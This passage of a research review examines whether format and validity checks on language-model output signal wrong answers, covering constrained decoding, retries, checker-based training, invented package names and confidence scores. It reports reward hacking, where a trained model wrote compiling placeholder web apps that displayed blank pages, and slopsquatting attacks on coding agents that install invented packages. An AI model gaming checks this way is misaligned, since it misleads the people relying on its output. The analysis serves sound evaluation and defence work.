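| Two-step arithmetic | 33% | 10% | 43% | 5% |
| Boolean logic | 33% | 82% | 14% | 33% |
| Tracking who holds a key | 99% | 29% | 0% | 17% |
| Joining last letters | 79% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing a calendar action | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 61.5% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 11.0% |

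In arithmetic, a malformed output was much more likely to be right than a valid one, possibly because the models wrote out their working, which broke the format but helped them reach the answer. In Boolean logic, a malformed output was a clear warning. A guess between "true" and "false" would be right half the time, so 14% accuracy suggests that many of the malformed outputs contained no readable answer. The last three rows are less informative, because the models hardly ever got two of the tasks right and produced only about eight malformed outputs on the third.

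Ray attributes the Boolean result to malformed outputs often containing the right value. By these figures, that explanation fits arithmetic better, where 29% of all outputs were right but malformed, compared with 10% in Boolean logic. The table also combines three models, so differences between them may explain some of the contrast.

In Ray's figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, by contrast, 47% of valid outputs were right without blocking, and practically none of the malformed ones were. A failed format check was therefore a strong warning of a wrong answer, and blocking removed that warning. Blocking raised the share of valid outputs from 82.6% to 98.9%, but the share of right answers fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence of how often large models have this problem.

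### Does blocking make answers worse?

Researchers have disagreed about this for more than two years. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared strict JSON output with looser instructions and with free answers that a model converted to the required format afterwards. Strict formats tended to hurt reasoning but could help with classification. For example, JSON output improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on a medical diagnosis task.

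Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the blocking itself. They tested six open models on 500 competition mathematics problems, first with a plain prompt, then with one that described the required JSON, and then with that second prompt plus blocking. Describing the format lowered the share of right answers by at most 5.2 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by another 9 to 28 points. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the share fell from 70.8% to 47.6%.

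Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and attribute such losses to differences in prompts and expected formats. When they kept both the same, constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains came from constraints on content, such as requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

They also prove that blocking can't lower the chance of a right answer if the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same and the constraint allows the right answer. By the formula above, blocking divides the probability of that answer by F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T. Each factor is at most 1, so the probability stays the same or rises.

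This is compatible with the distortion in the A/B example because the table assumes that A and B each have only one valid ending.

| | One free attempt | One attempt with blocking | Free sampling, invalid outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer that starts with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Valid answer that starts with B | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Invalid output | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking leaves the chance of a right answer at 10% if B is right and raises it from 0.9% to 90% if A is right. Neither chance falls, as the proof requires. The distortion appears only in comparison with the last column, which the proof doesn't consider. There, discarding invalid outputs gives the right answer 92% of the time if B is right. Blocking also makes failures harder to see, because if B is right, a free attempt fails visibly 89.1% of the time, while an attempt with blocking gives a valid but wrong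 answer 90% of the time.

Much of the disagreement with Reddy and colleagues arises because their comparison counts a right answer in the wrong format as right, while the proof counts it as wrong. They also report a stricter score, which requires both a right answer and a valid format. On the same mathematics problems, the largest model's strict score was 47.0% without blocking and 47.6% with it. For the other five models, the change ranged from −0.4 to +3.4 points. If the prompts were the same in both comparisons, almost all of the loss came from right answers in malformed outputs, which made up about 24% of the largest model's outputs. Blocking makes the results less useful to a reader who could have understood those answers, but not to a program that would have rejected them.

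The strict scores don't always agree with the proof. On a set of easier problems, the largest model's strict score fell from 91.1% to 86.4% with blocking, so the two settings must have differed in some other way.

### When the checker rejects correct programs

Whether the constraint allows the right answer explains much of a second disagreement, about computer code. Mündler and colleagues found that blocking type errors increased the number of correct programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same six models and found that it produced fewer correct programs in nearly every setting. For example, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without blocking and 72.3% with it.

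The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some correct programs, such as those that use a function before defining it. In one case, the checker blocked such a call, and the model switched to an unlikely continuation and its output degenerated. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the losses to programs that exceeded the limits of 1,000 tokens or five minutes. But only 3.5% of Qwen's programs exceeded a limit, so at least 6.5 of the 10 points must have another cause.

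Mündler and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by first letting the model write freely and keeping every program that compiled. They generated a new program with blocking only when the first one failed to compile, so false rejections couldn't spoil a program that was already correct. Their result shows the effect of blocking on a second attempt, while Biagiola and colleagues tested blocking that was always on.

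Biagiola and colleagues also tested syntax checkers that accepted different amounts of the target language. With a complete checker, blocking increased the number of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. With incomplete checkers, the models produced up to 97% fewer correct programs than with the complete one. Blocking therefore makes false rejections more harmful than they are in an ordinary check, where someone can still look at the rejected program.

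False rejections may also explain Ray's most striking result. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with and without blocking, but the share with the right details was 91.5% without blocking and 48.0% with it. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the blocking software had allowed everything the validator accepted, it would have had almost nothing to block, and the results should have been nearly the same. Either the prompts differed or the software enforced stricter rules than the validator, perhaps a fixed order of fields or particular spacing. Ray notes that results can depend on the software that runs the model, and one of the small models scored differently in vLLM and SGLang.

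### What the software can still record

One way to keep the warning is to delay the blocking. Reddy and colleagues had the model write a draft without blocking, then write its final answer with blocking and the draft in view. This raised the largest model's strict score on the competition problems from 47.6% to 58.6%. In Ray's small test of four models, 40.7% of answers were right when the models solved the problem first, compared with 26.8% when they had to answer directly in the schema. A program can also check the draft for violations that the final answer can't contain, such as an invented diagnosis code.

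The software can also log the rejected mass at each step. In the A/B example, the rejected mass is zero at the first token, 99% after A, and zero after B. Both final outputs are valid, but the log shows that the software forced only the A output. The software has to log the probabilities from before rescaling, because rescaling gives the only legal ending after A a probability of 100%. For a whole output, Reddy and colleagues add up the logarithms of F, which gives −4.6 for the A output and 0 for the B output.

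Some software doesn't calculate the full rejected mass. To save time, Mündler and colleagues' program picks a token, checks only that one, and picks again if it is illegal. In one test with Gemma 2 2B, the first choice was legal 99.4% of the time. A log would contain the rejected tokens and their probabilities, but not the probabilities of illegal tokens the program never picked.

The share of probability that constrained decoding would remove varies widely between models. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) measured this share, without blocking any tokens, in models that write out the grammatical structure of spoken sentences. Illegal tokens received an average of 15.7% of the probability at each step in a model for planned speech, and 11.7% in one for spontaneous speech. In models that were given the structure's brackets in advance, the share was at most 0.001%.

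A large rejected mass often reflects only the format. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON. For the first few tokens, nearly all the probability fell on illegal ones, because the model would normally have begun with prose such as "Ok". With illegal tokens blocked, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The forced format may have contributed to the error, but a model that begins most of its answers with "Ok" will have a high rejected mass on easy problems too. It would therefore make sense to log the mass for the answer separately from the mass for brackets and field names.

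Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, logged a similar quantity, which they call a "probability cost", in a system that recommends software services from a closed list. The cost was higher when fewer of the model's unblocked outputs were valid, as expected, because both figures reflect how much probability falls on invalid outputs. They didn't test whether recommendations with a higher cost were wrong more often. Some of the conflicts concerned separators and brackets, which are weak evidence of whether the model has chosen the right service.

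In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested six older models on multiple-choice questions, using various prompts. They measured accuracy and how much probability fell on the permitted answers, which is 1 minus the rejected mass. Prompts that put more probability on the permitted answers tended to give higher accuracy for two models trained to follow instructions (correlations of 0.86 to 1.00), but lower accuracy for two models without such training (−0.42 to −0.91). Listing the choices in the prompt moved nearly all the probability onto them, but didn't necessarily help the model pick the right one. These correlations compare prompts, so they don't show whether a single answer with a high rejected mass is more likely to be wrong.

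Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a rule for when the rejected mass can be ignored. Some of it may belong to other wordings of a permitted answer, such as "bathtub" for "whirlpool bath", but these can't change which answer comes first if the rejected mass is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top answer has a probability of 55% and the second 35%, the rejected mass is at most 10%, and adding all of it to the second answer would bring that answer to only 45%. In the "smoker" example, the rejected mass is 50% and the gap only 10 points, so a system could reasonably send that field to a person.

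Reddy and colleagues go further and use the rejected mass to choose between answers. When their program writes several drafts, it can keep the final answer that required the least blocking. This assumes that less blocking means a better answer.

The experiment by Mündler and colleagues indirectly tests this assumption. They used blocking only for programs that had failed to compile, so if a program compiled on the second attempt, the model had broken a rule on the first, when it wrote freely. The table compares these programs with those that compiled the first time. Its figures are calculated from the number of compilation errors and the share of correct programs that the researchers report for two sets of problems.

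| Model | Programs that compiled only with blocking | Correct among these | Correct among those that compiled freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99 | 15% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 36% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26 | 65% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 34 | 62% | 72% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 97 | 29% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21 | 71% | 81% |

For all six models, the programs that needed blocking were correct less often than the others, even though blocking had removed the original violation. The gap is large for the two smallest models and for CodeLlama. For the other three it is only 7 to 10 points, which could be due to chance with so few programs. Difficult problems may also cause both the compilation errors and the wrong answers. The need for blocking can still serve as a warning, but only if the software logs where it intervened.

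## Does the warning survive retries, training and attackers?

Many systems rerun the model whenever an output fails the check and return the first output that passes, which is even simpler than constrained decoding. Developers also use checkers to train models, and coding agents (models that edit files and run programs on their own) often fix their violations before anyone sees them. These practices all reduce visible violations, but they don't necessarily make the rest of the output more accurate. Outsiders can also make an invented package name valid by registering it.

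### Retrying until the output passes

Suppose a model has the following rates on two prompts.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 10% |
| Valid but wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Violation | 5% | 50% |
| Right after retries | 95% | 20% |
| Wrong after retries | 5% | 80% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.05 | 2.0 |

Retrying discards outputs with violations, so the shares of correct answers and of valid but wrong answers grow in proportion. On the hard prompt, half of the outputs contain a visible violation, and 40 of every 50 valid outputs are wrong. With retries, the user therefore gets a wrong answer to that prompt 80% of the time, yet the answers to both prompts look equally clean. The only remaining sign of the difference is the number of attempts, which averages 1/(1 − violation rate).

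If the system receives equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, this number is a useful warning.

| Attempts needed | Share of all answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 6% | 79% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 80% |

Without a log, the user would know at most that 43% of all answers are wrong. Systems that retry should therefore log their attempts, which adds almost no overhead. The number of attempts in a single run gives only a rough estimate, because the first answer to the hard prompt passes half the time. Running the same prompt several times gives a better estimate.

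The number of attempts is misleading if violations have little to do with other errors. A prompt that produces 45% right outputs, 5% valid but wrong outputs and 50% violations also takes two attempts on average, but its final answer is right 90% of the time. The pattern was similar on Ray's arithmetic problems, where malformed outputs were right more often than valid ones. It therefore helps to log which rule each rejected output broke.

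### Training on the checker's results

Reinforcement learning can use a checker's result as a reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely, depending on

(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model writes eight programs, of which four compile and one is correct. The table compares two ways of scoring them. The compile-only score gives one point to every program that compiles. The layered score gives half a point for compiling and another half for being correct.

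| | Programs | Push with compile-only score | Push with layered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles and is right | 1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Compiles but is wrong | 3 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Does not compile | 4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

With the compile-only score, training reinforces the right program and the wrong programs that compile by the same amount. The layered score still reinforces those wrong programs a little, because they score above the group's average, but this stops once most programs in the group are right.

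Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web apps. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code), the share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the apps' quality, which another model judged from screenshots, stagnated. The model had learned to write a short valid skeleton filled with repeated or placeholder text, which compiled but displayed a blank page. Quality improved again when the reward also included a score from a model that read the code and judged whether it did the task. Yang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

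The same thing happened with a larger model that could run the compiler itself. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to fix programs that did not compile. When the reward depended only on whether the code compiled, the share of repairs that compiled rose quickly and then fell, while the share that were correct stagnated or fell slightly.

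The layered reward worked better, but a large gap between validity and correctness remained. Li and colleagues continued the training from the same point in two ways. With the layered reward alone, 86% of the agent's repairs compiled and 48% were correct. When the training also scored each step of the agent's work, the figures were 90% and 53%. A check on the finished repairs would therefore have caught 26% of the first version's failures and 22% of the second version's. (Another model judged correctness by comparing each repair with the developers' own, so these shares are estimates.)

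The agent could compile its code as often as it liked, so these figures exclude violations that it made and then corrected. Only the record of its work shows the total. The version trained with step scores solved more problems than the other version, yet took fewer steps on average (17.0 versus 23.5). Counts of steps or attempts are therefore hard to compare between two versions of an agent, even if they help to identify hard tasks within one version.

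Some proposals reward each edit instead of the finished program. In *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, Zhang (2025) calculates a reward from changes in the errors that compilers and similar tools report. Zhang proves that the reward is never negative for a step that improves every measured quantity, but those quantities don't include whether the program does what the user wanted.

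A checker can also filter training data. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on examples without invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with the originals. The last two columns show the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a test of general programming.

| | Invented packages, before | Invented packages, after | Problems solved, before | Problems solved, after |
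|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | 72.6% | 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | 18.3% | 4.3% |

Of the two versions of the model, the one that invented fewer packages was worse at programming. Among models without this training, the number of invented packages was a fairly good guide to programming ability. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models that invented fewer packages tended to score higher on HumanEval. The chess model that Liu, He and colleagues rewarded for legal moves broke a similar pattern. Making forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate either.

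These experiments show that training can make the violation rate useless for comparing models. They do not show whether a remaining violation is still a sign that the individual output is unreliable. As in the earlier example of a model that can't handle some inputs, that depends on whether training cuts violations by the same factor on easy and hard inputs.

### A few habits account for many violations

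Developers can also target a model's typical violations without retraining it. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes PALLA, a program that learns to recognise these violations. It collects sample outputs from a model, runs a checker on them and groups the failures by error message. A second model then writes small Python functions that recognise each group from unfinished text. PALLA keeps a function only if it catches invalid samples and rejects almost no valid ones. During generation, the software stops an output as soon as a function recognises a violation, blocks the token that led to it, and starts again.

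Kim and colleagues tested five open models on tasks that included writing programs in MLIR, a format compilers use internally. For Qwen2.5 7B, one function that looked for three nonexistent operations, including "torch.aten.softmax", caught 35% of the invalid programs. The three most active functions caught 52%, and all 20 caught 74%. For the other four models, the three most active functions caught 22% to 40%.

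The habits differed between models. On average, a model's own MLIR functions caught 69% of its invalid programs, but only 24% of those from other models. Some functions relied on a particular model's style rather than a hard constraint, so they can reject many valid programs from another model. For example, one TypeScript function rejected any output that began with a blank space or line. This worked for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose outputs that began this way were almost always empty, but it would have rejected most of the valid programs from Gemma 3 12B.

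This clustering suggests that some violations are local errors. A model that always uses the wrong name for a common operation will break the rule whenever a task needs that operation, even if it can do the rest correctly. A violation that isn't one of the model's recurring errors might be a stronger warning. Kim and colleagues did not test this, since they did not compare the rest of the code in programs with and without recurring violations.

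The TypeScript results provide some indirect evidence. In one case, blocking the learned patterns raised the share of programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the number of problems with at least one correct program in ten attempts rose from 16 to 29 out of 50, so violations had evidently spoiled some otherwise good programs. For the other models, the number rose only slightly or stayed the same. They may still have improved, because additional correct programs for a problem already solved don't raise the count.

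Removing one type of error can also reveal another. In 500 TypeScript samples from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the first set of functions reduced one type of syntax error from 260 to 7, while another type rose from 23 to 51. A model that makes few errors may provide too few examples to learn from. Gemma 3 12B wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, and the functions learned from its few failures caught only 4% of its invalid programs.

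PALLA's extra token use shows why a log should include the reason for each retry. On TypeScript, Qwen2.5 1.5B used about ten times as many tokens as it did without the functions, because it made many mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B used five times as many, although it made fewer mistakes. It often finished a solution and then added an explanation that was not code, so the software threw away nearly the whole output. In that case, a high token count is weak evidence of the solution's quality.

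### How often models invent packages

Invented software packages are among the best-studied violations of a closed list. Python programmers install packages from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026 and checked the packages in their answers against both registries in November. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to recommend packages in four languages. The table shows the share of package names that were invented, with Churilov's figures in the first five rows and those of Djire and colleagues in the rest.

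| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 14.6% | 28.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 44.8% |
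| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.1% | 33.7% | 53.9% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 35.6% | 30.0% | 40.8% | 49.1% |

The two groups had different tasks, so only part of the gap between them is due to the models. Churilov's figures are close to those for the best commercial models of 2024, which supports Kalai and colleagues' prediction that errors about arbitrary facts persist as models improve.

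Checkers for package names often reject valid names. Python's built-in modules, such as "math", are not on PyPI, and Djire and colleagues found that counting them as inventions raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. A package can also have a different name in code than in the registry, as with the image library Pillow, which programs import as "PIL". Churilov's earlier estimates were about a quarter higher, largely because they counted such cases as inventions.

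*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22% of the crates (Rust packages) in generated code were invented, ranging from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus. But about 45% of the inventions were real modules in the wrong place, such as "thread", which belongs to the standard library. Leaving the prefix off a module's name is a local mistake and hardly a reason to distrust the rest of the program. Other frequent "inventions", such as "trefcell" and "thashset", look like the real types RefCell and HashSet with a stray "t" in front. If the researchers' program misread a tab character as a "t", the true rate is lower than reported.

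Rates of invented names in real use may differ from those in tests. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and 2024. It found 285 invented names among 1,984 distinct Python modules (14%) and 21 among 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%). These rates count each name once. They would be lower if every mention counted, because popular real packages appear many times. For newer models, the paper reports 47 invented names among 403 Python modules and 21 among 325 JavaScript packages. It also seems to report that 132 of those 47 invented Python names appeared only once, which is impossible, so the newer figures need caution.

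When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into the prompts, the share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points. An invented name in response to such a prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model.

### When someone registers an invented name

If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation command fails and does no harm, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out. But almost anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can find out which names models often invent and publish malicious software under one of them. A lookup will then accept the name, turning a violation into a valid-but-wrong output that can infect a computer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports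 in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Coding agents make the attack more dangerous because they install packages without a person checking the name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents don't inspect packages before installing them and that none first runs any of the available security tools. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes the same weakness for invented code repositories and "skills" (add-ons for agents).

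The most common inventions are also the most attractive to an attacker. Churilov found 2,282 invented package names, and all five models had produced 104 of them. These 104 names made up 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Just over half of the 104 were one character away from a real package, and many of them may therefore be slips too. If attackers registered even a few dozen common invented names, a lookup could miss a large share of the mentions while still catching most of the distinct names.

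This seems to be rare so far. Within about six months, other people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of the packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Krishna and colleagues describe a placeholder package whose author used its description to warn programmers that they had not checked their chatbot's code. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

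Churilov's list of the 104 names became public by accident, which allowed a comparison between published and unpublished names. Other people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the main comparison could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10% or more.

### How well the defences work

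A lookup can check a package's age as well as its existence. Krishna and colleagues count a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. Suppose a model's training data end in January, and in May an attacker registers a package name that the model often invents. An age check would flag the package, which an ordinary lookup would accept. But it would also flag legitimate packages registered after January, including any that an agent had correctly found in up-to-date documentation. It would also stop flagging the attacker's package for later models whose training data end after May.

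A curated list does not have this weakness, because if a company allows only packages its staff have approved, registering a new name does not add it to the list. However, a curated list rejects more legitimate packages and needs constant upkeep. A list of banned names is easier to maintain but covers only known risks. PyPI has such a list, but when Churilov reported the names that all five models had invented, PyPI's rules still allowed 41 of them to be registered.

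When the model writes an installation command, PackMonitor, the program by Liu and colleagues, uses constrained decoding to allow only package names on a list. It stores the more than 700,000 names on PyPI in a form it can search quickly, so responses take only 7% to 28% longer.

In tests with five models, 3% to 8% of recommended packages were invented without PackMonitor. None were invented with it, because it allows only names on a list, but this doesn't show that the listed packages are safe. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly to include new packages, but copying the registry automatically would also add any names that attackers had registered. PackMonitor is therefore much safer with a list of approved packages or a minimum package age. It also covers only installation commands, not other places where a program can specify its packages.

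Blocking also doesn't ensure that the model picks the right package. Programs import Google's Protocol Buffers as "google.protobuf", but the package on PyPI is called "protobuf". If the model begins the name with "google-", PackMonitor can only steer it to a real package with that prefix, not to "protobuf". The models solved the same share of HumanEval problems with PackMonitor as without it, but those problems don't test the choice of package.

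Another approach is to search the registry first and put real package names into the prompt. In tests by Djire and colleagues, this lowered the average share of invented names by 11 percentage points in Python and by 23 to 25 points in Ruby and Rust, but raised it by 13 points in JavaScript. An attacker's package could also appear in the search results.

Djire and colleagues also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task. They counted a package as useful if it was the one they had based the task on, or if its description was among the closest to that package's. With the models' usual settings, about 70% of the names were real. But averaged over all models and defences, only 13% to 15% of the recommendations were useful, even when the ten closest packages counted. This standard is strict, because a package with a very different description may still do the job, but a real name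 is still weak evidence of a good recommendation.

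## What should a system do when a check fails?

When a lookup rejects an invented package name, the system still has to handle the rest of the program. It could delete the name, request a new program or call in a programmer. The violation should affect that choice only if it adds information the system doesn't already have. Many systems can also measure the model's confidence in its answer. If violations occurred only in low-confidence outputs, a confidence score would give the same warning and would cover valid outputs too. Skinnider's invalid molecules tended to be unlikely strings, which suggests that this is at least partly true.

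### Three ways to measure confidence

Token likelihood uses probabilities that the model calculates anyway. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) compares ways of combining these probabilities into one score for queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Multiplying them gives longer queries lower scores. If each of 40 tokens has a probability of 98%, the product is only 45%. Averaging them can hide a single unlikely token. If 39 tokens have a probability of 100% and one has 10%, the average is still 98%. The average worked better on BIRD, a test set with long queries, and the product worked better on the shorter queries in Spider, another test set.

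*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages uncertainty over only the five most uncertain positions in a program, because one wrong operator can break it. The study measures the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1. For the model Qwen3-14B, using the five positions instead of the whole program raised the average AUROC from 0.657 to 0.728.

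Agreement between samples is a second measure. The system generates several answers to the same question and counts how many match. For SQL, it can run the queries and compare the results. For ordinary text, another model usually has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, propose a cheaper score for short factual answers. It considers only the first token that carries content, and takes the 100 most likely candidates for that position:

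first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100, where H = −Σ p ln p

and p is each candidate's share of their total probability. If one candidate has all the probability, the score is 1. If ten candidates share it equally, the score is 0.5. On two sets of questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement among samples. Combining the two added only about 0.02, so they measure much the same thing. The score is less suitable for a hospital letter, where the first token reveals little about the tenth diagnosis.

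Measuring agreement required ten extra answers, so first-token confidence takes about one-eleventh as much generation. In *Code Is More Than Text*, scoring by token uncertainty took 2.29 seconds per programming problem, and measuring agreement among programs took 7.10 seconds. RDKit parses a molecule in less than half a millisecond. Parsing therefore takes far less computation than sampling, but it saves little compared with likelihood, which requires almost no computation beyond generating the output. A parser also works when the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities.

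### Errors the model is confident about

Confidence scores miss some errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt until it answered wrongly. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the setting. A validity check would also miss these errors, because they were factual, but they show that a second signal could help.

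*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) found that simple rules can catch confident errors. The researchers wrote short programs, called assertions, to check the output of image and medical classifiers. One looked for cars that vanished from a video and reappeared moments later. Another compared the vehicles detected by a self-driving car's camera with those detected by its laser scanner. Not all of the rules are hard constraints, since a car can disappear behind a lorry.

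Kang and colleagues inspected 50 flagged cases for each of six assertions and found that the model was wrong in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion. With 50 cases, a measured 88% is compatible with a true figure between about 76% and 94%. In the video test, the assertions caught errors in detections that had higher confidence than about 94% of all the model's detections. A monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed these errors. The 88% to 100% error rates cover only the flagged cases, so they do not show whether the model's other detections in the same video were worse than usual.

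Whether violations coincide with low confidence can depend on the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two systems for the probability that a label applied and, separately, for the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 1, but for one label Qwen3.8-27B gave averages of 0.11 and 0.42. The other system, Jev, had an average violation of 0.142 when its answers were uncertain and 0.018 when they were confident. Qwen's violations did not shrink as its confidence rose, so a confidence score could not have replaced the check for that model.

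The two systems also broke the rule in different places. Their probabilities correlated at 0.87, but the sizes of their violations correlated at only 0.18. If difficult inputs were the main cause of violations, we would expect their violations to overlap more.

### Do checks and confidence work better together?

Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested the combination fairly directly. They scored queries by token probability, with and without information from running them. A query that names a nonexistent column does not run, so running queries partly serves as a check for violations. The table shows the AUROC of their best method, which ignores unimportant tokens such as extra spaces.

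| Model and score | BIRD, confidence only | BIRD, with running | Spider, confidence only | Spider, with running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, average | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.643 | 0.650 |
| GPT-3.5, product | 0.597 | 0.730 | 0.711 | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, average | 0.638 | 0.779 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, product | 0.563 | 0.712 | 0.648 | 0.653 |

Running the queries helped a lot on BIRD and hardly at all on Spider. The study does not explain exactly how the result affected the score. If queries that failed to run moved to the bottom of the ranking, the gains for GPT-3.5 are roughly consistent with a third of its wrong queries failing to run on BIRD and 2% on Spider. This assumes that the failing queries previously had about the same confidence scores as other wrong ones, since moving them would have added nothing if they were already at the bottom.

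GPT-3.5's results on BIRD weaken that explanation. The same information raised its scores for agreement between samples by at most half a percentage point, even when agreement was measured without running the queries. The large gain for token probability also comes at least partly from identifying queries that are wrong by definition, so it isn't evidence that a violation casts doubt on anything else.

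Hasson and Guo (2025), in *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, trained a classifier to locate errors within a query. It used 72 features of each part, such as whether a name existed in the database and whether two values had compatible types. Over all parts, its AUROC was 0.765, while token probabilities did no better than guessing (0.491). But for table names, where a lookup ought to help, the classifier scored only 0.483. Most of the wrong tables may have been real tables that did not suit the question. The overall score is probably high partly because some kinds of part are wrong more often than others. Hasson and Guo did not test the classifier and token probabilities together.

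*Code Is More Than Text* combined token uncertainty, agreement between plans for the program, and tests the model wrote itself. A program that did not compile failed all its tests. The tests and token uncertainty were only weakly correlated (0.18). In one experiment, removing the tests lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62, while removing token uncertainty made almost no difference. A compiler alone would presumably have added less than the tests did, because tests examine what a program does.

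Other studies of code deliberately leave the question open. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), for example, considers only programs with valid syntax because a compiler can catch the rest. A signal that takes more computation may also outperform both. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) cites work by Richardson in which a model that judged SQL queries had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for signals such as agreement. Combining judges from two providers gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

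### What each response requires

A system can respond to a violation in several ways, and it can combine them.

| Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Delete the item | The checker rarely rejects correct items |
| Generate the output again | New outputs are right more often, as well as valid |
| Distrust the whole output | The rest of flagged outputs has a measured lift in this domain |
| Send the output to a person | The same lift, and the costs of a review and a missed error |
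| Count the violation | The violation rate is stable on familiar inputs |

A system can delete a nonexistent diagnosis code without evidence about the rest of the letter, because the code is wrong regardless. Under the formulas of Shakarian and colleagues, this deletion raises precision without lowering recall. But the letter may then lack a diagnosis, so the system should mark where it deleted the code.

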